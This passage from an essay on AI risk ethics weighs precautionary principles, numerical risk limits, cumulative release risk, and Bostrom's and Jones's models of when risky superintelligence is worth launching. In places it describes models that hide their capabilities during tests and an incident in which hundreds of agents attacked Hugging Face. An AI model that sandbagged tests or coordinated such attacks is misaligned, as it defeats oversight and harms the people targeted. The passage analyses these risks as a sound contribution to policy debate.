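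Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to long-term risks fairly weak, and say they are only somewhat confident of the connections. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours ranks the subject below its top priorities for people choosing a career. This is partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on the problem, which has little to do with the size of the danger.

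Someone who fears a human tyrant most may want a well-meaning developer to build powerful AI first. That argument depends on what rivals would do, and it is complicated by a link between human takeover and AI takeover. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to take more risks, and so to ignore warning signs and skip precautions while developing powerful AI, which would make them the most likely to lose control of it.

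Some precautions reduce one danger but worsen another. Restricting a powerful model to a few trusted people makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but gives those few an advantage over everyone else. Publishing the model removes that advantage but also makes the model available to criminals. A developer that leaves out the risky capability avoids this tradeoff, at least for its own model.

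## What precaution requires and how much risk is too much

"Better safe than sorry" is little help when publishing a powerful AI model and restricting it are both dangerous. It also doesn't specify how grave a danger must be, or how much evidence of it is needed, before a developer must hold back. Premise 1 of the argument against building, that the risk is grave, depends on both.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) states a rule that Price thinks commentators on AI often neglect: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A zoo can accept a 1% yearly chance that a parrot escapes, but it should do something about a 1% chance that a tiger does. Few people would reject this rule, but people disagree about what it requires when the probability is unknown.

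### Weak, strong and proportionate precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists adopted a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998, under which whoever proposes a dangerous activity bears the burden of proof.

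Under weak precaution, OpenAI couldn't refuse to guard Astra's files just because nobody had proved that thieves would steal them. Strong precaution would have required OpenAI to show that Astra was safe enough before going ahead.

Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Weak precaution rules out that reasoning, so it is less trivial than critics claim when they say that no reasonable person waits for complete certainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precaution because every option, including a ban, carries some possible risk to health or safety, so a rule against all such risks forbids both acting and refraining. Such a rule would forbid OpenAI from building GPT-6 Cyber, because criminals might use the model to attack a hospital.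 It would also forbid OpenAI from choosing not to build it, because criminals might get into the same hospital through a flaw that the model would have found.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks, since most versions apply only to severe dangers. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds this reply incomplete because a precaution's side effects can also be severe, in which case the principle still supports both taking the precaution and forgoing it. Another reply is that people should apply the principle only to the danger at hand. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection is taking a precaution against that infection, even if the drugs encourage resistant bacteria. Steel reasonably objects that there is no good reason to ignore the risk of resistant bacteria when making the decision.

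Some defenders of precaution argue instead that the duty not to do harm is weightier than the duty to do good. Steel answers that this can't justify a regulation, because passing one is an act that may itself do harm. His answer is convincing for governments but has less force against a company deciding what to build. A company that leaves out a capability is refraining from acting, so anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it can require less justification for that restraint than for a law.

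Steel's own solution is proportionate precaution. Any use of the principle has to specify how much evidence of danger is enough, how bad the harm would be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must be consistent, meaning the same rule doesn't also recommend against it. It should also be efficient, meaning people should choose the consistent precaution with the smallest downsides.

The rule "avoid anything that might possibly lead to a hospital shutdown" fails the consistency test for the reason Sunstein gives. A narrower rule might be "if tests show that a model can break into well-defended systems without help, keep that skill away from the public". This rule seems consistent, because nobody has comparable evidence that keeping the skill from the public would shut down hospitals, provided that defenders can still use it. Efficiency would then favour restricting access over never building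 the model, as long as both met the same safety target. A critic could fairly answer that the two don't offer the same safety, because thieves can steal a restricted model. People still have to decide how much safety to require before Steel's method can help them choose a precaution.

### Gardiner's core principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more definite rule for extreme cases. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein repeats Gardiner's example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks wiser.

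Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life. It would prefer a choice worth either 7 or 6 to one worth either 15 or 5, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and applies the rule only if:

1. nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. the people deciding care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
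3. the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept;
4. the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions because its harms are uncertain and might be catastrophic, while stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable. It is much less clear that frontier AI meets them.

The first condition is the easiest to defend. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. The economist Milton Friedman denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, because people's choices show what probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that making choices doesn't show knowledge of the odds, since his dogs make choices too. He does think complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often give a range such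 as "above 1% but below 5%". Many people, however, would find even a 1% chance of extinction alarming enough to justify precaution without maximin.

The second condition is the most disputed. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". That seems right about AI as a whole, but a developer who leaves out one risky capability loses only what it would have added to a safer system, which might be a great deal in medicine and almost nothing in advertising. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction would qualify on his reading, though a patient who will die without a new drug may still think the gains matter.

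Nearly everyone would agree that extinction or an engineered pandemic meets the third condition. But the cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable outcome. A single company's restraint guarantees very little if rivals continue, and a world that stops building AI still has nuclear weapons and natural pandemics. The principle therefore fits a joint decision by all developers better than a decision by one.

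The philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedent or analogy, even if it is very improbable. AI-assisted attacks on computer networks easily meet this standard. An AI system killing everyone has no precedent, so the argument for that threat relies on smaller failures and on theory. When about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, they showed that agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend, but they came nowhere near threatening humanity. The attack makes loss of control a credible threat, though people can still reasonably disagree about extinction. Sunstein warns that genetically modified crops and nuclear power were once standard examples for maximin, and he thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

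Steel thinks the principle achieves little even when all four conditions hold, because those conditions make the decision easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, nearly any sensible rule recommends it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a related criticism, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

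Two cautious rules can also lead to opposite choices. In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and people can treat it with iron acetate or leave it alone. The treatment would do some harm to animals that drink from the lake (valued at −5), but the death of the lake would be worse (−12). Scientists disagree about what will happen.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
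|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Leave it alone | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, leaving the lake alone is the better choice, because its worst result is −12 rather than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that people could have achieved in the same column. Treating the lake falls short by at most 5 and leaving it alone by at most 7, so treatment is better under this rule. The two rules lead to different choices partly because the lake might die whatever anyone does. A defender of risky AI who believes that humanity may well die out without it is in a similar position, and might prefer minimax regret. For someone who thinks humanity is fairly safe at present, both rules favor not building it, since losing everyone is a greater regret than missing a cure.

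Sunstein settles on a rough comparison rather than a strict rule, weighing how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives against how much people would lose by avoiding it. A society that spent everything on eliminating one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left to deal with a lesser disaster that had a 90% chance of happening. But when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples.

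### Limits in numbers

Some regulators have set numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees dangerous workplaces, published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public on whom it is imposed for society's benefit. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, and operators must reduce risks between those levels as far as is reasonably practicable. For a single accident that would kill 50 people or more, it suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

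The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a far more permissive limit for AI in 2023. His "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and he put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that much else threatens to wipe us out, and the hope that AI will save us from those other dangers is worth a 2% risk.

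If AI developers spread that risk evenly over 20 years, each person's chance of dying from it would be about 0.1% a year, ten times the British limit for the public. Even over a century it would be about twice the limit. And the British limit for individuals doesn't take into account that everyone would die together. If the limit for accidents that kill 50 people became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing all eight billion would be

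1/5,000 × 50/(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹²

or roughly one in 800 billion a year. The Health and Safety Executive has never proposed such a limit, and natural dangers probably exceed it already, so it can't serve as a practical standard. It does show how far Aaronson's number is from ordinary safety regulation.

Aaronson could reply that AI, unlike a factory, might reduce the risk of extinction from other sources. His reasoning holds if AI would reduce that risk by more than 2 percentage points and no safer kind of AI would do the same. Both claims need evidence, and people who doubt them would be exposed to the 2% risk from AI anyway.

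Häggström doesn't give his own value for the Faust parameter, but he places it far above 10⁻³⁰, since even crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped start a world war. Häggström also places the parameter well below the present danger from AI, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

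### Two per cent at a time

Aaronson's 2% is for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately, because a company that accepts 2% for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, and its rivals could do likewise. He calculates that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction passes one half at the 35th release:

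1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks may well be correlated, because many models are trained with similar methods. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the shared method is fatally flawed, and that otherwise every release is safe. The total risk then stays at 2% however many models companies release. In a mixed case, all the releases might share one 1% risk, and each might add an independent 1%.

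| Source of each release's 2% risk | Chance of extinction after 35 releases |
|---|---|
| Entirely independent | 51% |
| Half shared, half independent | 30% |
| Entirely shared | 2% |

Correlation also changes how much people can learn from harmless releases. If the risk is entirely shared across models, a few harmless releases are good evidence that the method is sound, provided the models are equally capable. A flaw in training might do no damage until a model is able to act on it, so the safe release of a weak model is little reassurance about a much stronger one.

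But safeguards are less reliable together when a single cause can make them all fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these chances would put the chance that all three fail at one in a billion, but one fire could destroy them all. Several filters that rely on similar AI models might also miss the same attack, so a developer shouldn't multiply their failure rates either.

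The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds a similar difficulty in the precautionary principle, which has no fixed scope. People can apply it to one release or to a whole series of releases and get different answers. One slightly more advanced model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so precaution might permit or even require its release, even if the whole series might be dangerous enough to call for a halt. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, calls such situations cases of cumulative risk. A danger threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it is usually vague and no single release seems to cross it.

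Vredenburgh compares some AI dangers to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for decades without visible trouble because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. But reserves everywhere can eventually fall so low that one shock brings down the system. Central banks now run stress tests for this weakness. She thinks society needs similar tests as it comes to depend on AI in many connected places, and she doubts that politicians will choose a wide enough scope on their own.

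A frontier developer has less excuse for judging the risk of each release separately, because it plans its next model before it has released the last. It can set a risk limit for the whole series and estimate how much of that limit each release uses up. A company can't set a limit for its rivals' models, so an industry-wide limit would have to come from a government or an agreement.

### What the estimates are worth

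Any such limit requires an estimate of the risk, and published estimates vary widely. The table shows estimates from three sources. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his figure at an event in September 2025. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

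| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers (median) | Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
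| Superforecasters (median) | The same | 0.38% |
| Amodei | Chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI | 25% |

The researchers' two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the researchers gave it twice the probability. Different groups answered the two questions, but if a change of wording can double the result, that suggests the estimates are unreliable. In the tournament, the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', and neither group has a record of predicting extinctions. Amodei didn't say what would count as going badly or by when, and his 25% may include disasters that nearly everyone would survive.

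Estimates like these also lack the evidence behind ordinary safety figures. An engineer can estimate how often a familiar valve will fail because thousands have already been used. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who says one could make a political scientist give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would act on that number.

The numbers show that many people who know the field consider catastrophe a realistic possibility, which is what Gardiner's fourth condition requires. They can't be used to determine whether a release is under or over a 2% limit.

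### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

With a high enough number of possible deaths, even an absurdly small probability seems to forbid almost everything. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk counts only people alive today. Nick Bostrom has estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future. Counting them gives

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰

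or ten billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's other estimates assume that humanity settles other galaxies or runs human minds on computers. They are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ leads to trillions of expected deaths, and then nobody could justify crossing a street.

Philosophers associate this trouble with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. In Stanford CIS's *Can We Properly Prepare For The Risks Of Superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin warns that with probabilities such as 0.000001%, the large numbers "are going to break the formula every time". Abandoning the formula can also cause problems. One proposed version of precaution rejects every option that has any chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome, which would also rule out crossing the street.

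Judging risks by expected value can also seem to give too little weight to large disasters. A 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die (0.0005 expected deaths) counts as better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies (0.001), but a cautious person might reasonably choose the second.

None of this does much to excuse AI developers if the risk is close to the published estimates. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations, and people routinely take precautions against 2% risks. For this reason, Häggström now considers the argument from future lives an impractical detour. The objection about tiny probabilities matters more for a developer that can show its model's risk is one in a billion, but no frontier developer has shown that.

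### The Trinity test

People have risked everyone's lives before. Ahead of the first nuclear test, Trinity, physicists in the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the reaction spread around the world. Most of the physicists thought this very unlikely, and three of them were assigned to check. The test took place in New Mexico in July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere.

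Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a report dated 1946, a year after the test. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, because hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. But they also wrote that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking. Häggström stresses that those in charge of the test didn't know the atmosphere couldn't ignite, although we know it now.

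The Trinity physicists could work out a margin of safety by comparing the energy that the air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nobody has a similar equation for whether a new AI model will seek power, so developers have to rely on tests of its behaviour. But an AI company can release a model to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, whereas the physicists could not have set off only part of the bomb. That advantage disappears if the failure cannot be reversed. In both cases, the people who wanted to go ahead also judged whether the evidence of safety was good enough.

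### Who has to prove what

In science, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that something exists. This keeps false claims out of the textbooks, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it can be a bad rule for practical decisions. If mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aeroplane's engine, the airline should delay the flight even if the evidence is too weak for a scientific journal, because a missed defect could kill the passengers, while a false alarm would only delay them by an afternoon. So a developer that says "nobody has proved our model dangerous" may be right scientifically and still have no good reason to release it.

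Häggström would put the burden of proving safety on AI developers. That burden needn't require certainty. Drug companies, for example, only have to show that a medicine meets a set standard, not that it can never hurt anyone. This answers the common objection that such a burden would stop all progress because nobody can prove that anything is completely safe.

Häggström's own criticism of safety tests raises a harder problem, because no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A model that knows it is being tested may also hide what it can do. He calls the procedure largely circular, since testers can trust their results only if they already have reason to think the model isn't deceiving them. If he is right, a developer couldn't meet the burden of proof for a sufficiently clever model by testing alone, and demanding proof would amount to a ban until someone found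 better evidence.

Decision-makers can act on incomplete evidence by building in a safety margin. Toxicologists traditionally set the permitted human dose of a food chemical at a hundredth of the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals. OpenAI did something a little like this when it tightened its rules for Astra before it had proof that the model was at the Critical level.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal to split the burden of proof. People who want to restrict an activity would have to provide some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm, and the activity's proponents would then have to supply the information needed to approve it. This seems fairer than making a developer answer every imagined disaster. It also gives companies a reason to look for danger, whereas under the rule "safe until proven otherwise" a company might do better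 not to look.

For the most capable hacking models, critics have already met their share of the burden of proof, because the developers' own tests provide the evidence of serious harm. The rest falls on the developers, and by Price's rule it should grow with the damage a failure could do. A company might reasonably vouch for its own office assistant after modest testing. For a model that could contribute to a permanent catastrophe, it should have to convince people who don't profit from the release, and show them how much of the acceptable risk its earlier models have already used up.

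## Whether the expected benefits can justify the risk

A developer that can't prove its model safe may still argue that the benefits are worth the danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI system might find ways to save most of them. If so, declining to build it would also lead to deaths, and the benefits might be sufficient justification for the risk, contrary to premise 4 of the argument against building.

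### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this argument in the most detail. He thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison opponents sometimes make. A roulette player can survive by putting the gun down, but a patient with advanced heart disease may have only months left because his small daily risk of death adds up. An operation could kill him at once or give him many healthy years.

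Everyone alive is in a similar position, on this view, because ageing will kill us within a few decades if nothing else does. Superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, warn that building it would kill everyone, but Bostrom answers that everyone alive today will die without it too.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. He also leaves out stranger questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally. He says his results are one consideration among several and don't by themselves support any particular policy.

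### The break-even risk

In Bostrom's simplest model, society either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

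(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the limit would be

x < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%

The general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life became twice as good as well as 20 years longer, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

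These limits are break-even points, and few people would accept a risk close to them. At a 90% risk that everyone dies immediately, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, but only because the other 10% chance brings 1,400 years of life. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would toss a coin for twice their remaining life if tails meant instant death. This suggests that people value each extra year a little less than the one before.

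Following estimates from health economics, he treats the value of a life as proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as good, so a person would want about a 60% chance of winning before taking a bet that would either double their remaining life or end it. But 1,400 years is still about 14 times as good as 40 on this scale, so the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 93%.

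### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out delay. A patient might postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the launch risk by a constant fraction g every year. If p is the risk of launching today and r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

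or immediately if the result is negative. He also considers discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. It replaces m₀ + r in the formula with m₀ + r plus the discount rate. For a launch that would carry a 50% risk today, the formulas give these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay, 3% discounting | Risk at launch, 3% discounting |
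|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |

If future life is not discounted, waiting is pointless when research reduces the risk very slowly, because too many people die before the risk falls much. A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly. Discounting favors a longer delay, because it shrinks the value of centuries of future life but hardly affects the danger of dying soon.

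The better life would be after the launch, the more risk is worth accepting to launch sooner. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year. If life afterwards is no better than now, launching immediately is best when the risk is below 15%. If life is twice as good, the threshold is 25%. It never rises above 34%, however good life becomes, because a better life also means more to lose if the launch goes wrong.

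Häggström points out that launching at once is sometimes the best choice under the model, even with a 95% risk of killing everyone. In the basic version without discounting, that happens only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. The result is still alarming, but it depends on assuming that people have almost nothing to gain by waiting.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after a powerful enough system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In his more detailed model, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. The best plan is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full release.

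He also adds safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass all three of three tests less than 1% of the time. A system with a 20% risk would pass all three 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. The tests would therefore expose a very dangerous system but would be poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would work even less well if a model could recognise a test and behave safely during it.

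The advice to hurry and then pause also assumes that a developer can safely hold a dangerous system while studying it, but the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this kind of risk in its model, in which a month's pause is worth taking when the protection it gives to later development exceeds the danger the laboratory faces during the pause.

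A pause can also go wrong politically. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including secret development in less careful countries, a shift to military projects, and a temporary halt that becomes permanent. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, AI might also advance suddenly and more dangerously when the halt ends.

### When a safer option exists

The 97% limit applies when the alternative is never to launch. If the risk is avoidable, the developer should compare launching with a safer way to get the same benefit, which makes the limit far lower.

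The following calculation isn't Bostrom's, though it uses his assumptions. Suppose that a five-year wait would bring the launch risk down to 1%, and that people die in the meantime at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year. About 88% of them would live to see the launch, and the average person would live 4.7 years during the wait. Life expectancy would be

4.7 + 0.8825 × 0.99 × 1,400 ≈ 1,228 years

Launching now gives (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 1,228 only if x is below about 12%. Other waits give other limits:

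| Wait that brings the risk down to 1% | Launching now is better only if its risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% |
| 5 years | 12% |
| 10 years | 22% |
| 20 years | 39% |

Even the 12% threshold is probably too high. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it overstates deaths over the next few years because most people die old. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. At that rate, about 4% of the population would die during a five-year wait, not 12%, so launching now would be better only if its risk was below about 4%. The correction matters less for waits of several decades, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

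Many researchers think the risk is higher than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether countries would gain from a moratorium, assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe. It cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Some of these disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control, might leave people alive. But anyone who puts the risk of universal death at 15%, and thinks five years of research could reduce it to 1%, should want to wait even on Bostrom's assumptions. It is harder to say whether five years would be enough, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk.

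### People whom the average hides

An average can rise while most people lose. Suppose life extension is expensive and only a tenth of the population gets it. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years

and the simple model would accept any risk up to 77%. Nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom assumes that everyone benefits, and treats the question of which countries or companies would gain most as outside his scope. Hansson's rule that each exposed person must get a fair share of the advantages would forbid this launch, however high the average.

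People would disagree about timing even if everybody got the treatment. A healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die within five years, so in the five-year example she would gain from an immediate launch only if its risk was below about 1%. For someone with about five years left to live, the limit would be about 63%.

Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing view that someone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour protecting the young. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

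That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would gamble with their grandchildren's. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This seems to overlook a difference in what each would lose. A grandmother may miss a life extension that nobody has ever had if society waits, while her granddaughter loses the ordinary life she could otherwise have expected if the launch fails.

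In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that the risk can represent the expected share of the population killed. Yet killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years would be monstrous. A defender could reply that a shared gamble is fairer, because nobody gets to live for centuries through the deaths of others, and that launching a risky technology is different from picking out victims. But the gamble is worse in one respect, because a failed launch would leave nobody alive, while the massacre would leave about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild.

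### Future people and what people want

That difference has no weight in a person-affecting model. Häggström is especially angry about this because much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He thinks the restriction lets Bostrom disown the recommendation to hurry by saying it only follows from one moral view. He calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

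The charge seems a little unfair, since the paper states its restriction openly and philosophers often work out what a single view implies. But the conclusion changes a good deal if people care even slightly about what happens after them. If a launch has a 50% risk today and the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula, without discounting, implies that people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

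This result doesn't depend on counting trillions of possible people. Some philosophers hold that bringing a happy person into existence doesn't benefit that person, and that altruists should focus on people who already exist. But many existing people want humanity to continue, and a model of their interests should include that wish.

The model also leaves out other things people want. It measures how many years they live and how good those years are, but someone might care more about her religion, or about living in a world she can understand. Häggström doubts that Bostrom's single-minded focus on well-being matches most people's preferences. Even a successful launch could leave people who don't want rejuvenation worse off. A defender could answer that they would lose nothing because they could refuse the treatment, but they could not refuse the launch itself, and they might not want to live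 in a world full of thousand-year-old people.

The surgical comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient chooses his own operation. Bostrom's calculation might give people a good reason to consent, but it can't replace their consent.

The model also counts a failed launch as immediate death. Permanent misery under a tyrant or a misaligned system could be worse than death, which would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, perhaps in good conditions, which would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable.

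### Growth against extinction

Longer life does most of the work in Bostrom's argument. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks instead how much risk would be worth taking to become richer. In his simple model, advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says the risk figures are invented to show how the tradeoff works. Society should keep using the AI as long as

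value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Economists estimate the value of life from the money people want in return for accepting small risks of death. For an average American, this puts a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. The AI is worth using at first because this ratio is below 10, which is the 10% growth from the AI divided by its 1% risk of death. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the ratio rises. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10.

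How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. With a higher γ, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
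|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

For the first row, the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the rule falls to 5, which is already less than 6, so society should stop immediately in every row of the table. A change of one percentage point in the yearly risk therefore changes the recommendation from forty years of AI to none, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction that precisely.

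When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. On Jones's scale, with γ at 2, a year of an average American's life is worth 6 units now and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth. Infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven.

The exception is AI that reduces death rates, which Jones notes could make large risks bearable because the gain and the danger are both measured in lives. His model and Bostrom's are therefore closer than they first appear. A developer who can prevent deaths has a stronger case than one who promises only faster growth, whose case is weak unless the risk is very small.

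Jones also expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. This supports the developer's case only if the new wealth reaches poor people. Like Bostrom's simplest model, Jones's simple model contains no safer alternative. All growth comes from the risky AI, and waiting doesn't make it safer.

### Whether the benefits need the risky capability

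The prospect of curing cancer can justify building only the capabilities that help to cure it. A system that designs drugs doesn't need to be able to break into hardened browsers, and a non-agentic system such as Scientist AI might suggest treatments for people to test. If narrower systems can provide most of the medical benefit, a developer can't use that benefit to justify building a more dangerous system.

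Bostrom accepts that narrower AI, or medical progress without AI, could considerably delay the best launch date. Confidence that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years could be enough to justify waiting 50 years for superintelligence, because the risk of dying during that wait would be no higher than in ten years today. In the example of a five-year wait, if narrower medical AI only halved the death rate during the wait, the risk limit for launching now would fall from 12% to about 7%.

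Bostrom thinks systems short of superintelligence are unlikely to bring large reductions in mortality quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. That is reasonable, but a superintelligence's treatments would presumably need trials too, and in his basic model the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. A superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting side effects accurately. A narrower system might also do this to some extent, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

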